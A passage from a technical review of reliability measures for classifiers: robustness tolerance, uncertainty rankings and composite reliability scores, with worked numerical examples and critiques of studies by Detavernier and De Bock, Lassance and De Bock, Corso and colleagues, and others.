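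Take two classes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and one feature whose observed value has probability 0.5 in the first class and 0.25 in the second. The joint probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, so the global tolerance is 0.2/1.2 = 0.167. For the local tolerance, the equation is

(0.4 + t)(0.25 + t) = 0.3

which gives t = 0.228 and ε = 0.228/1.228 = 0.186. As a check, this ε lowers the predicted class's factors to 0.489 and 0.407 and raises the other's to 0.511 and 0.389. Both products are 0.199.

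The two measures are close here, but they diverge as features are added. If we add ten coin flips to this example, the global tolerance falls from 0.167 to 0.0002, while the local tolerance falls only from 0.186 to 0.042. The local tolerance still falls because each extra feature adds another pair of probabilities that might be wrong, and the measure allows for all of them being wrong in the most harmful direction at once.

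Unlike the global set, the local measure's set contains only naive Bayes models, so it allows for wrong probabilities but not for a wrong assumption of independence. Two blood tests whose results usually rise and fall together break that assumption, and no value of ε below 1 is certain to cover the resulting error.

### Other ways to measure the error

Epsilon-contamination is only one way to let a distribution vary. In their newest paper, Detavernier and De Bock extend the local measure to two others. A total variation limit of δ lets the probability of any event change by at most δ. A chi-squared limit instead restricts the sum of the squared changes, each divided by the learned probability, so it allows only small absolute changes to rare values. For the example with joint probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, solving for the tie gives three different tolerances:

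| What varies in each factor | Local tolerance |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-contamination | 0.186 |
| Total variation | 0.114 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.058 |

All three describe the same prediction by the same model. The meaning of a tolerance of 0.1 therefore depends on which kind of error it refers to, and a threshold set for one kind does not apply to another.

The choice among the three versions seems to matter less when they are used to rank predictions. On 11 public datasets, the average area under the accuracy-rejection curve ranged from 0.877 to 0.884 across the versions for naive Bayes, and from 0.878 to 0.880 for generative forests. The chi-squared version did best for naive Bayes and the total variation version did best for generative forests, but the differences are small.

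For a generative forest, the calculation runs from the leaves of each tree up to its root. At each leaf, it subtracts the joint probability of a rival class from that of the predicted class. At each split, it chooses the branch weights within the allowed range that most favour the rival. The prediction is unchanged if the average over all trees is positive for every rival. The leaf probabilities stay fixed, so the calculation does not account for errors in them.

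All these measures have the advantage of needing only one trained model, whereas the ensemble measures in the same paper required training ten on resampled data.

### Extending the measure to any probabilistic classifier

Most modern classifiers, including the neural networks discussed so far, learn the probability of each class given the input but not how common the input is, so neither the global nor the local measure applies to them. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) solves this by measuring model error in relative terms.

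The distance between the learned distribution P and another distribution Q measures how much the odds of two events can differ between them. For events A and B, the ratio of the odds is P(A)/P(B) divided by Q(A)/Q(B). The distance is one minus the smallest such ratio over all pairs of events. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 0.5 when the largest difference in odds for any pair is a factor of two.

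To overturn a prediction, Q must raise the runner-up relative to the top class by at least a factor of p₁/p₂. Lassance and De Bock prove that a distribution at exactly the matching distance can do this, and that none at a smaller distance can. So

tolerance = 1 − p₂/p₁

The probability of the input cancels, so p₁ and p₂ can be either joint probabilities or the ordinary class probabilities that any such classifier outputs. The formula also works for continuous features. These properties make the measure much more widely usable, but it loses the information about rare inputs that distinguished the global measure from confidence. The input with joint probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 now has the same tolerance, 0.667, as the input with joint probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002.

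With many classes, the new tolerance can be high even when the prediction is probably wrong. Suppose a model gives one diagnosis a probability of 0.2 and 40 others 0.02 each. The tolerance is 0.9, because the odds would have to change by a factor of ten for another diagnosis to become equally likely. Yet if the probabilities are right, the prediction is wrong 80% of the time. The diagnosis is clearly the best single guess, but a doctor would not want to act on it without further tests.

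### Choosing between classifiers

Lassance and De Bock first checked whether the new measure tracks accuracy, comparing it with Correia and colleagues' local measure on generative forests. Both tracked accuracy well on one dataset, but on a dataset of student outcomes the local measure did poorly and the new one did better. They report similar behaviour on the other datasets. This is surprising because earlier studies found that local measures, which use the structure of the model, often beat global ones. Lassance and De Bock suggest that those studies' focus on naive Bayes models or on discrete features might explain the difference, but they leave the question open.

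Their main application is choosing which of two classifiers to use for each case. They rank the candidate models by accuracy on held-out validation data and use the best one by default. They switch to the second best when the ratio of its tolerance to the best model's is above a threshold. One version sets the threshold to maximise accuracy on the validation data. A more cautious version sets it where the second model has its largest advantage on the cases whose ratio is above it.

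The experiments used 15 datasets and three kinds of tree-based model. On 10 datasets, the direct version did better than always using the best model, and the cautious version did so on 11. Four existing methods, which choose models by looking at similar validation cases, did so on between 4 and 10. When 5% of the training and validation labels were deliberately made wrong, the direct version did better than always using the best model on 9 datasets and the cautious version on 12, compared with 3 to 7 for the existing methods.

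These counts make the gains look bigger than they are. With clean labels, the cautious version beat the single best model's accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points, and by about 0.03 points on average. The direct version gained up to 0.46 points on one dataset but lost 1.4 on another, and did slightly worse than the single best model on average. With 5% wrong labels, the cautious version gained at most 0.26 points. The method seems to do little harm under mild label noise, but the improvement is barely noticeable.

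The experiments also lack an obvious comparison with switching models according to their confidence, although Lassance and De Bock acknowledge that uncertainty measures could serve the same purpose. The results therefore do not show that tolerance itself is responsible for the gains, and with only two classes it is very unlikely to be.

### When tolerance is just confidence

With two classes, the runner-up has probability 1 − p₁, so the tolerance is

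1 − (1 − p₁)/p₁ = 2 − 1/p₁

This tolerance always rises with confidence. A confidence of 50% gives a tolerance of 0, 75% gives 0.667 and 95% gives 0.947. The measure therefore ranks predictions exactly as confidence, the margin and entropy do, so the accuracy-rejection curves are identical, and averaging a ranking by tolerance with a ranking by confidence leaves the order unchanged.

In the two-class case, this tolerance can be correctly interpreted as a measure of both uncertainty and robustness, but it contains no more information than confidence does. If confidence ranks errors badly at a new hospital, the tolerance ranks them equally badly. Detavernier and De Bock had foreseen that one number might measure both, and wrote that it would be a "perfect reliability measure" because it would capture both aspects, but the two-class case suggests otherwise.

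It also inherits the model's overconfidence, as Lassance and De Bock warn. They recommend calibrating the model before calculating tolerance. For a classifier that turns logits into probabilities in the usual way, the formula becomes

tolerance = 1 − e^(−gap)

where the gap is the difference between the top two logits. For the earlier prediction with a gap of 2.94, the tolerance is 0.947. Temperature scaling with T = 3 lowers it to 0.625, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.997. The robustness radius of the same prediction stays the same throughout. So a model can appear to tolerate more error simply because someone has made it more confident.

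The guaranteed robustness radius discussed earlier is gap/L, where L limits how fast the gap can change. If one value of L applies to the whole network, this radius ranks predictions in the same order as the tolerance, for any number of classes. The true radius may rank them differently because it also depends on how steeply the network's output changes around each input.

### What the guarantee requires

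Let Q be the distribution that generates the new data. Lassance and De Bock state that if the distance between P and Q is smaller than a prediction's tolerance, the model predicts the same class as a classifier that knows Q exactly. No classifier can be right more often than that one, so no better prediction is possible from the same input.

The guarantee holds only when the actual distance is within the tolerance, and the tolerance doesn't measure that distance. In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical scans, 90% of flagged nodules were malignant at one and 30% at the other. A model with 90% confidence has a tolerance of 0.889 at both. At the second hospital, the odds of malignancy are 0.43 instead of 9, a drop by a factor of 21, so the distance is at least 0.952. This exceeds the tolerance, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the model is wrong about 70% of the flagged nodules.

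The distance can also be large when the best predictions haven't changed. Suppose an old type of scanner produces 1% of the images at the first hospital and 10% at the second, with no other difference. The odds that an image comes from the old scanner rise by a factor of 11, which makes the distance 0.909. With two classes, the guarantee then covers only predictions with more than 91.7% confidence. But for any given image, the probability of disease is the same at both hospitals, so the best prediction is too. If the second hospital has a kind of case with probability zero under P, the distance is 1 and the guarantee covers nothing.

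Epsilon-contamination imposes a different but equally strict condition. A mixture with weight 1 − ε on P keeps at least 1 − ε of every probability in P. So for a prediction with a global tolerance of 0.04, the guarantee requires that no combination of class and input become more than 4% rarer relative to its old frequency. A real move between hospitals would almost certainly violate this condition.

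Even when the condition holds, the best classifier can be wrong, and a shift that stays within the tolerance can make errors more common. For two classes, a distance of d can reduce the odds in favour of the predicted class by at most a factor of 1 − d. A calibrated prediction with 95% confidence starts with odds of 19 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.947, which gives these limits:

| Distance between old and new data | Lowest possible chance that the prediction is right |
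|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 90.5% |
| 0.9 | 65.5% |
| 0.947 | 50% |

At the edge of its tolerance, the prediction may be no better than a coin flip. These limits would be more useful for deferral than the tolerance alone, but they require an upper bound on the distance. That bound is hard to get from a sample of cases because the distance depends on the most extreme pair of events, however rare. A hospital with enough labelled cases to attempt it would do better to measure the model's error rate directly.

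Tolerances can help compare two predictions even when the size of the shift is unknown. If one prediction has a tolerance of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the guarantee covers the first under every shift for which it covers the second. With two classes, the first also has a higher lowest possible chance of being right at every distance up to 0.9. This is a reason to defer the less tolerant prediction first. That prediction is not necessarily more likely to be wrong, though, because a particular shift may do most of its damage to the predictions with the highest tolerances.

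## Ranking predictions by uncertainty and tolerance together

Only experiments can show whether the predictions that tolerate the least model error are also the ones most often wrong. Detavernier and De Bock have run most of these experiments. Ranking predictions by tolerance often identified errors about as well as ranking them by uncertainty, and sometimes better. Ranking by both usually did not outperform the better measure alone, but it reduced the risk of relying on the worse one.

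### Artificial data

In 2025, Detavernier and De Bock used artificial data so that they could control the size of the shift. Each case had one of three classes and four features, each with two to four possible values. The test distribution was 70% a distribution that fits the assumptions of naive Bayes and 30% a random one that doesn't. To create a shift, they mixed a second random distribution into the training data with a weight of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier on only 25, 50 or 100 cases. For each of the nine combinations, they drew 100 training sets and ranked 1,000 test cases by five uncertainty measures and by global and local tolerance.

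With 100 training cases and no shift, tolerance was about as good as uncertainty at finding errors. The uncertainty rankings got worse as the training sets shrank and the shift grew. The tolerance rankings got worse only in the hardest setting, with 25 cases and the largest shift, and they also varied less from one training set to the next. Local tolerance did slightly better than global tolerance when the training set was small and there was no shift, but global tolerance did better when there was also a shift.

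This kind of shift suits global tolerance because both use epsilon-contamination, which mixes one distribution with another, although the experiment contaminates the true distribution and the measure contaminates the learned one. Mixing in a random distribution also adds a similar small amount of probability to each of the 216 combinations of class and features. This hardly affects common inputs but can obscure the pattern in rare ones, which global tolerance tends to defer first.

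### Fourteen public datasets

In March 2026, Detavernier and De Bock repeated the comparison on 14 public datasets covering subjects such as credit approval, breast cancer and student grades. They removed all continuous features, used at most 3,000 cases per dataset, and trained naive Bayes and generative forest classifiers, usually on 60% of the cases. They compared the two tolerances with six uncertainty measures, three from a single model and three from an ensemble of ten, and scored all eight by AU-ARC, the average accuracy over all amounts of deferral.

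For naive Bayes, local tolerance was the best measure on 6 datasets, and no other measure was best on more than 3. For generative forests, it was best on 7. They then made the task harder for naive Bayes by training it on 50 cases and replacing each feature value in the training data with a wrong one 20% of the time. Local tolerance was then best on 9 datasets.

Counting wins favours local tolerance, because the six uncertainty measures split the remaining wins between them. Averaging the published scores over the 14 datasets gives a different picture:

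| Measure | Naive Bayes | Naive Bayes, 50 corrupted cases | Generative forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability | 0.893 | 0.829 | 0.847 |
| Ensemble total uncertainty | 0.896 | 0.834 | 0.879 |
| Ensemble epistemic uncertainty | 0.880 | 0.827 | 0.886 |
| Local tolerance | 0.887 | 0.842 | 0.896 |
| Global tolerance | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.861 |

For naive Bayes with ordinary training data, local tolerance scored highest on the most datasets but had a lower average than total uncertainty, because it scored much lower on a few. On a set of heart scans, for example, it scored 0.892, while total uncertainty scored 0.950. When the training cases were few and corrupted, local tolerance also had the higher average. This supports the claim that tolerance is relatively more useful when the learned probabilities are poor.

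However, the corruption again resembles the kind of error that the best-performing measure, local tolerance, allows for. Replacing 20% of a feature's values turns its distribution within each class into a mixture, with weight 0.8 on the original distribution and 0.2 on another. Local tolerance contaminates a naive Bayes model in the same way, one factor at a time. In both studies, the best measure under the hardest conditions was the one that most closely matched the artificial shift. The shift caused by moving to a new hospital may not resemble either artificial shift. The March experiment also corrupted the training data and left the test data clean, whereas in practice the new data are often noisier.

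### Repeated splits and fixed amounts of deferral

In September 2026, Detavernier and De Bock also compared their three versions of local tolerance with uncertainty measures. This comparison is more reliable because it averages over ten random splits of each dataset. All but one of the datasets have two classes, and they added no shift. For naive Bayes, the differences nearly disappeared. The best version of local tolerance had an average AU-ARC of 0.884, compared with 0.882 for total uncertainty and 0.879 for one minus the top probability.

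For generative forests, local tolerance scored about 0.88, close to epistemic uncertainty at 0.877 and well above one minus the top probability at 0.842. The forests' confidence was an unusually weak baseline. Accuracy was 83.8% after deferring the least confident 10% of cases but only 81.4% after deferring 90%, so the most confident predictions were less accurate than average. The forests learned the probabilities in each leaf by maximum likelihood, which assigns zero probability to any class absent from that leaf in training. This may have produced many predictions with unjustified certainty, and smoothing the probabilities might have closed some of the gap.

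The best measure also depended on how many cases the user deferred. At 10% deferral, total uncertainty gave the highest average accuracy for both classifiers, though only by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. At 90%, a version of local tolerance did best for naive Bayes, and epistemic uncertainty did best for the forests. Detavernier and De Bock therefore decline to name a best measure.

### Averaging two rankings

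If uncertainty and tolerance make different mistakes, using both might find more errors than either alone. *Robustness and uncertainty*, from December 2025, introduced a simple way to do this. One ranks all the cases twice, by uncertainty and by tolerance, with the least trusted case first each time. The combined score of case i is

hᵢ = γ × (rank by uncertainty) + (1 − γ) × (rank by tolerance)

and the user defers the cases with the lowest scores first. With γ = 1, only uncertainty counts, and with γ = 0, only tolerance does. If two scores are equal, uncertainty decides.

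Suppose a two-class model makes five predictions, A to E, and gets B and D wrong. Uncertainty here is one minus the top probability, and γ is 0.5.

| Prediction | Correct? | Uncertainty | Global tolerance | Rank by uncertainty | Rank by tolerance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | no | 0.40 | 0.004 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | yes | 0.45 | 0.03 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
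| D | no | 0.30 | 0.002 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| E | yes | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Uncertainty alone would first defer C, a common input with a near tie between the classes. Tolerance alone would first defer A, a rare input with a very confident prediction. Both predictions are correct. The two errors, B and D, are moderately suspicious by both measures, so the combined ranking defers them first. Its AU-ARC is 0.87, compared with 0.75 for either measure alone. Any γ between 0.4 and 0.6 would put both errors first, but γ = 0.9 would give the same order as uncertainty alone.

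Averaging the raw numbers would not have worked here. All five tolerances are between 0 and 0.03, while confidence (one minus the uncertainty) ranges from 0.55 to 0.98, so the average of the two ranks the cases exactly as confidence alone does. Rescaling the tolerances first would make the result depend on the scale chosen, and it isn't clear how many points of confidence a given amount of tolerance is worth. Using ranks removes the need to choose a scale.

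Ranks also discard the size of the differences between predictions. Two neighbouring predictions with 99.9% and 99.8% confidence are one place apart, and so are two with 90% and 60% confidence if no prediction falls between them.

### Choosing the weight

The December study tried a range of values for γ on the training data and kept the one with the highest AU-ARC. The classifier has already learned from those cases, so it makes fewer and different errors on them than on new ones. The chosen weight may therefore suit only the training data.

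The March study therefore adds a correction μ between −1 and 1:

- if μ is positive, the corrected weight is (1 − μ)γ + μ, which moves it towards uncertainty
- otherwise, the corrected weight is (1 + μ)γ, which moves it towards tolerance

When γ = 0.6, the weight is 0.8 for μ = 0.5 and 0.3 for μ = −0.5. At μ = 1 or −1, the method uses only one measure. To choose μ, Detavernier and De Bock divide the training data into five parts and take the value with the best average AU-ARC across them. They did not set aside separate cases for this because they wanted to keep that data for the classifier.

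### A recount of the results

*Robustness and uncertainty* combined naive Bayes entropy with each tolerance on 14 datasets and concluded that the combination was best or a close second on nearly all of them. Its clearest example is breast cancer, where entropy had an AU-ARC of 0.9968, global tolerance 0.9961 and the combination 0.9978. After deferring 10% of the cases, the combination was over one percentage point more accurate than entropy alone, which more than halved the error rate despite the small difference in AU-ARC. For this reason, Detavernier and De Bock want to tune future versions for a chosen amount of deferral. The test set had only about 270 cases, so the improvement amounts to about three cases.

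The results are less favourable if a win requires the combination to score higher than both of the measures it combines. With global tolerance, the combination beat both measures on 8 datasets, tied with the better one on 1 and fell below it on 5. With local tolerance, it won on 4, tied on 4 and lost on 6. The combination did worst with epistemic uncertainty, which gave 4 wins, 2 ties and 8 losses when combined with global tolerance.

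In the March study, Detavernier and De Bock used aleatoric uncertainty for naive Bayes and total uncertainty for the forests, because these measures had performed best on the most datasets in the earlier comparison. The next table gives the average AU-ARC over the 14 datasets and the same strict count.

| Classifier and tolerance | Uncertainty alone | Tolerance alone | Combination | Beats both | Ties with the better | Below the better |
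|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, local | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.898 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Naive Bayes, global | 0.894 | 0.833 | 0.897 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Generative forests, local | 0.879 | 0.896 | 0.897 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Generative forests, global | 0.879 | 0.861 | 0.886 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

Over all 56 comparisons, the combination beat both measures 15 times, tied with the better one 26 times and fell below it 15 times. Detavernier and De Bock write that the combination wins in most cases, which is true only if ties count as wins.

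The combination looks better in the averages, where it scores highest in every row. A user who knew in advance which measure would do better on each dataset, and used that one, would average 0.898, 0.895, 0.899 and 0.891 in the four rows. The combination roughly matches this for naive Bayes and falls a little short for the forests. It is therefore useful mainly to someone who doesn't know which measure to trust, and there is little sign that it finds errors that both measures miss.

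The strongest evidence for a real gain comes from naive Bayes with global tolerance. Unlike confidence and entropy, global tolerance depends on how common an input is, so a small contribution from it may add information that they lack. The gains were still small. The largest was 0.0145, on a three-class survey of older people's health where the average accuracy was only about 50% under any ranking.

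### How far to trust the weights

For the forests, 23 of the 28 tuned weights were exactly 0 or 1, which means the method used one measure alone instead of combining the two. This explains the many ties. The method used the better measure in 18 of the 23 cases.

The weights that would have worked best on the test data were nearly always between 0 and 1. Better tuning might therefore produce larger gains, although searching for the best weight using the test answers will often turn up an in-between value that fits them by chance. Detavernier and De Bock acknowledge that the extreme weights may reflect overfitting.

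They also suggest that the weight γ indicates how important uncertainty and robustness are as sources of unreliability in a dataset, but it seems too unstable for that. For naive Bayes with local tolerance on a German credit dataset, the December weight was 0.53 with entropy, 0.63 with total uncertainty, 0.27 with aleatoric uncertainty and 0.06 with epistemic uncertainty. In March, the weight with aleatoric uncertainty was 0.76, while the best weight in hindsight was 0.10.

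The wins are not very stable either. Both studies combined aleatoric uncertainty with local tolerance for naive Bayes on the same 14 datasets, but they split the data and tuned the weight differently. The combination beat both measures on 6 datasets in December and on 4 in March, but only one dataset, on lymph node disease, was in both groups. That dataset has 148 patients, so the test set had about 60. With global tolerance, the combination won again in March on 4 of the 6 datasets where it had won in December, which is another reason to take that result more seriously.

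Scores can differ between studies by far more than combining the measures ever improved them. On heart disease data, aleatoric uncertainty scored 0.761 in the December study and 0.869 in the March study, probably in large part because the test sets contained different patients. Repeating the combination over many random splits, as the September study did for the separate measures, would show which gains are real.

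### Shift, attacks and independent tests

Neither study tested the combination under distribution shift, where it might be most useful. The March experiments with corrupted training data compared only the separate measures. A weight tuned on training data also cannot account for a later shift. If tolerance becomes relatively more useful at a new hospital, a weight of 1 from the old hospital will still exclude it from the ranking.

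Tuning can choose a poor weight even without a distribution shift. On a dataset of Portuguese students' grades, the tuned weight for naive Bayes with local tolerance was 1, while the best weight in hindsight was 0.01. The combination therefore scored 0.931, the same as uncertainty alone, while tolerance alone scored 0.944.

The experiments also leave out adversarial inputs. An attacker who widens the gap between a wrong class and the next-ranked class will often both lower uncertainty and raise tolerance, so a combined ranking might offer little extra protection. All the datasets are small tables of discrete features, and results for images or text could be quite different.

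No independent group appears to have tested the combination. Correia, Peharz and de Campos (2020) studied only tolerance in *Towards Robust Classification with Deep Generative Forests*, and de Campos had earlier worked with De Bock on the 2014 version of the measure.

Lassance and De Bock's work is the closest to an outside check, and its results seem to conflict with the March study. For generative forests, they found that local tolerance did worse than their own measure, which ranks two-class predictions exactly as confidence does. In the March study, local tolerance clearly beat confidence for the same kind of classifier. The difference could come from the continuous features in Lassance and De Bock's datasets, the size of the datasets, or the way the forests learned their probabilities. Lassance and De Bock also describe the earlier results on combining measures more cautiously, writing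 that a combination "sometimes" tracks accuracy better than either measure alone.

### Cases that arrive one at a time

The studies ranked a complete test set at once, but a radiologist usually has to decide about one patient before seeing the next. A rank has no meaning for a single case, and it can change when other cases arrive.

In the example with five predictions, B and D each have a combined score of 2.5 and A has 3, so the user defers B and D before A. Suppose two more predictions, F and G, arrive. Both are more certain than A, and their tolerances are between those of A and D. A keeps its ranks of 5 and 1, so its score stays at 3. The tolerance ranks of B and D each increase by two, which raises their scores to 3.5. The user now defers A first, although the uncertainty and tolerance of A, B and D have not changed.

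One solution is to compare each new case with a fixed reference set, such as a few thousand earlier predictions, so that its score no longer depends on which other patients arrive that day. If 30% of the reference cases are more uncertain than the new one and 10% have a lower tolerance, its combined score with γ = 0.5 is 20%.

However, a fixed reference set works well only while new cases resemble those in it. Suppose a new scanner makes every image so unusual that its global tolerance is lower than that of 95% of the reference cases. All the new cases then fall within the lowest 5% by tolerance. With equal weights, tolerance can change the combined score by at most 2.5 percentage points between them, so their order would depend almost entirely on uncertainty. The low tolerances would still be a useful warning about the scanner, but they would hardly help to choose which of its images to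 defer.

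## Averaging separate reliability scores into one number

A composite score averages a model's separate scores for accuracy, robustness and uncertainty into one number. Unlike combined rankings, which help with single predictions, it rates a whole model, so someone choosing between models can rank them easily. But an average can hide a serious weakness, and the result depends on how each score is scaled. Several assessments from 2026 therefore report the separate scores alongside the average or instead of it.

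### Five scores for more than 500 models

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, worked out a composite in unusual detail. They wanted to know whether techniques that improve one kind of reliability also affect the others. They used three image tasks from WILDS, a benchmark with real distribution shifts:

- recognising 182 animal species in photographs from wildlife cameras, with new cameras in the test data
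- classifying land use in satellite images, with later years in the test data
- detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes in microscope images, with new hospitals in the test data

They evaluated 234 existing models and trained another 287. Each model got five scores, where p is its accuracy on familiar data:

| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | p |
| Shift robustness | accuracy on shifted data divided by p, averaged over three shifted test sets |
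| Adversarial robustness | accuracy under attack divided by p |
| Calibration | 1 − (average ECE)/0.5, over the familiar and the shifted test sets |
| Detection of foreign inputs | average AUROC of four detection methods |

Two of the shifted test sets come from WILDS, and the third contains mildly corrupted images. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 3 steps on the 255-step scale. Foreign inputs are images unrelated to the task, such as satellite photographs or random noise given to the cancer detector.

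The composite is a weighted sum of the five scores. Corso and colleagues write that the weights should depend on the application, but they give every score a weight of 0.2. Suppose a model is right on 90% of familiar images, 72% of shifted ones and 45% of attacked ones, with an average ECE of 0.05 and a detection AUROC of 0.8. Its scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, so its composite is 0.78.

The two robustness scores are ratios because models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on shifted data. Dividing by p is meant to separate robustness from accuracy.

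### Nearly independent scores

Corso and colleagues then measured how strongly the five scores were correlated. They sorted the models into seven groups by technique and subtracted each group's average from its models' scores, so that differences between techniques would not create correlations. For most pairs of scores, R² was below 0.2, so one score explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other. At an R² of 0.2, knowing one score reduces the typical error in predicting another by only about 11%.

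Corso and colleagues think this is because a large network has so many adjustable parameters that training it for one property leaves the others free to vary. Whatever the cause, no score can replace another. Selecting a model for its accuracy or calibration, for example, reveals little about how it will respond to an attack.

Near-independence also makes the composite less informative about each score. The average would lose very little information if the five scores rose and fell together. If they are fully independent and vary equally, it explains only a fifth of the variation in each. A buyer who knows only the composite can then estimate a model's adversarial robustness with a typical error just 11% smaller than that of a buyer who knows nothing about the model.

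One exception was shift robustness and calibration, which were positively correlated on all three tasks, mostly because of models that started from pre-trained networks. Part of this correlation probably arises because the calibration score includes the shifted test sets. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on shifted images while its average confidence stays at 90%. Its shift robustness falls to 0.78 and its ECE on those images is at least 0.20, so the drop in accuracy lowers both scores.

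The formulas may also have affected a weak negative correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness. Earlier studies found the same trade-off, but dividing by accuracy would tend to produce a negative correlation even if there were no trade-off. Each adversarial score also comes from only 128 images. At 50% accuracy under attack, the standard error is over four percentage points, and noise of that size makes correlations look weaker than they are.

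### Which techniques raised the composite

The best ensemble scored higher on the composite than the best ordinary model, by an average of 0.12 over the three tasks. Ensembles improved most of the separate scores, but they hardly changed the detection of foreign inputs on the wildlife task. Some of the gain may have come from calibration alone, because Corso and colleagues fitted each ensemble's weights on held-out data. They note that doing this with a single model is the same as temperature scaling.

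Training on randomly altered images raised the composite score by about 0.08, and so did pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset and then adapts to the task. On the wildlife task, all four kinds of pre-training tested substantially improved robustness to distribution shift, calibration and detection. Only adversarial training consistently improved adversarial robustness, and it usually lowered accuracy slightly.

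On the cancer task, the pre-trained models were much less robust to attack than the ordinary ones, but their composite still rose because other scores improved. However, a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which funded the study, describes pre-training as improving all the reliability metrics while slightly reducing ordinary accuracy. Someone relying on that summary, or on the composite, might choose a pre-trained cancer detector without realising that it was easier to attack.

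### How an average can mislead

A model that is right 50% of the time on both familiar and shifted data gets a perfect shift score, because the score is a ratio. Consider a model for a two-class task with equally common classes that ignores its input and always gives the same answer with 50% confidence. No shift or attack changes its accuracy as long as the classes stay equally common, so both robustness scores are 1. It is perfectly calibrated, and its detection score is 0.5, the same as chance. Its composite is

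(0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.80

This useless model beats the earlier one, which was right on 90% of familiar images and scored 0.78.

Using ratios can also lower the composite when a model improves. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on familiar data, 70% on shifted data and 40% under attack. A new version reaches 90% on familiar data and is otherwise unchanged. The accuracy score rises by 0.10, but shift robustness falls from 0.875 to 0.778 and adversarial robustness from 0.5 to 0.444, so the composite falls by about 0.01. Using plain accuracies instead of ratios would fix this, but the composite would then depend more heavily on accuracy.

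Shift scores can exceed 1 because models sometimes do better on the new data. Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray network did better in Hanoi, probably because the labels were better.

Rescaling a score also changes how much it counts in the average. On the cancer task, all the models were more than 70% accurate, so Corso and colleagues rescaled accuracy to make 70% score 0 and 100% score 1. This would penalise the model that always gives the same answer, but it also makes each point of accuracy count more than three times as much as on the other two tasks, even though accuracy's nominal weight is still 0.2.

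Some gains in the composite also take very little effort. If temperature scaling lowers a model's average ECE from 0.20 to 0.10, its composite rises by 0.04, half the average gain from pre-training. But with two classes, deferring the least confident 10% of predictions would catch exactly the same errors as before.

### Minimums, thresholds and profiles

Two models can have the same average and opposite weaknesses:

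| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Shift robustness | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Calibration | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Detection of foreign inputs | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | **0.74** | **0.74** |
| **Minimum** | **0.10** | **0.60** |

X is right on 81% of shifted images and Y on 48%, so a hospital that expects new scanners and no attackers should prefer X. X is right on 9% of attacked images and Y on 64%, so a website that filters banned pictures should prefer Y. CSET similarly notes that adversarial robustness usually matters less in medical imaging than in content moderation.

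Taking the minimum prevents a good score from compensating for a bad one, but it would lead the hospital to choose Y. It also treats equal scores on different measures as equally bad when they aren't. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance, while an adversarial robustness of 0.5 means the model keeps half its accuracy under attack, which may be respectable.

Required thresholds suit both users better because each can set limits only on the properties it needs. The hospital might require 80% accuracy on images from elsewhere and an ECE of at most 0.05, which only X meets. The website might require 60% accuracy under attack, which only Y meets. Justifying the limits is difficult. Corso and colleagues set none, pointing out that aviation may allow only one failure in a billion hours, while far more failures are acceptable in medicine when the alternative treatment is also risky.

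A full profile lists all the scores, which keeps the most information but leaves the choice of model to the reader. Evaluators can also set thresholds, reject every model that misses one, and compare the profiles of the rest.

Averages make sense when the parts have the same unit and the weights mean something. If the hospital expects 80% of its images to be familiar and 20% shifted, X's expected accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 81% = 88.2%. No such calculation justifies adding a calibration score to a detection score, because a point on one isn't equivalent to any particular number of points on the other.

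Averages within a single property have the same problem. Corso and colleagues averaged over the three shifted test sets instead of using the worst result because they wanted the top models to do well on all three. But that is a reason to use the worst result, since a model that keeps all its accuracy on two sets and 40% of it on the third gets a shift score of 0.8, the same as a model that keeps 80% on each.

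They argue for the composite on the grounds that many applications need all five properties at once and that a single number makes it easier to see which techniques help overall. They acknowledge that it loses detail and call it "another tool by which models can be evaluated". CSET warns policymakers that a single technical specification or test for reliability "would be mistaken", and that gains on measured properties may not carry over to unmeasured ones, including real-world performance.

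A composite score is a reasonable first filter for a researcher comparing hundreds of models, as long as the separate scores are also available. But a regulator who approved a cancer detector on its composite score alone could approve one that fails at a new hospital.

### A composite for language models

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2025), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, proposed a similar score for language models and, unlike Corso and colleagues, attached deployment advice to it. They tested ten open models on five question-answering datasets and averaged three scores:

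- **calibration**, 1 − ECE/(the worst ECE of any model in the comparison)
- **robustness**, the share of accuracy that remains after typos, paraphrases and adversarial word changes
- **uncertainty**, the error-ranking AUROC, rescaled so that chance scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1

A result of at least 0.8 means a model is suitable for deployment with minimal supervision, 0.6 to 0.8 means it needs human oversight, and anything lower rules out safety-critical use. Accuracy isn't included, so a model that gets 70% of questions wrong could still reach the top tier if it were stable and reported its confidence well.

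Scaling calibration to the worst model makes each score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose one model has an ECE of 0.02 and its other two scores add up to 1.20, while a second has an ECE of 0.04 and other scores that add up to 1.45. If the worst ECE in the comparison is 0.06, the first model scores 0.62 and the second scores 0.59. Adding a model with an ECE of 0.12 raises these scores to 0.68 and 0.71, which puts the second model ahead and moves it from unsuitable for safety-critical use to usable with oversight.

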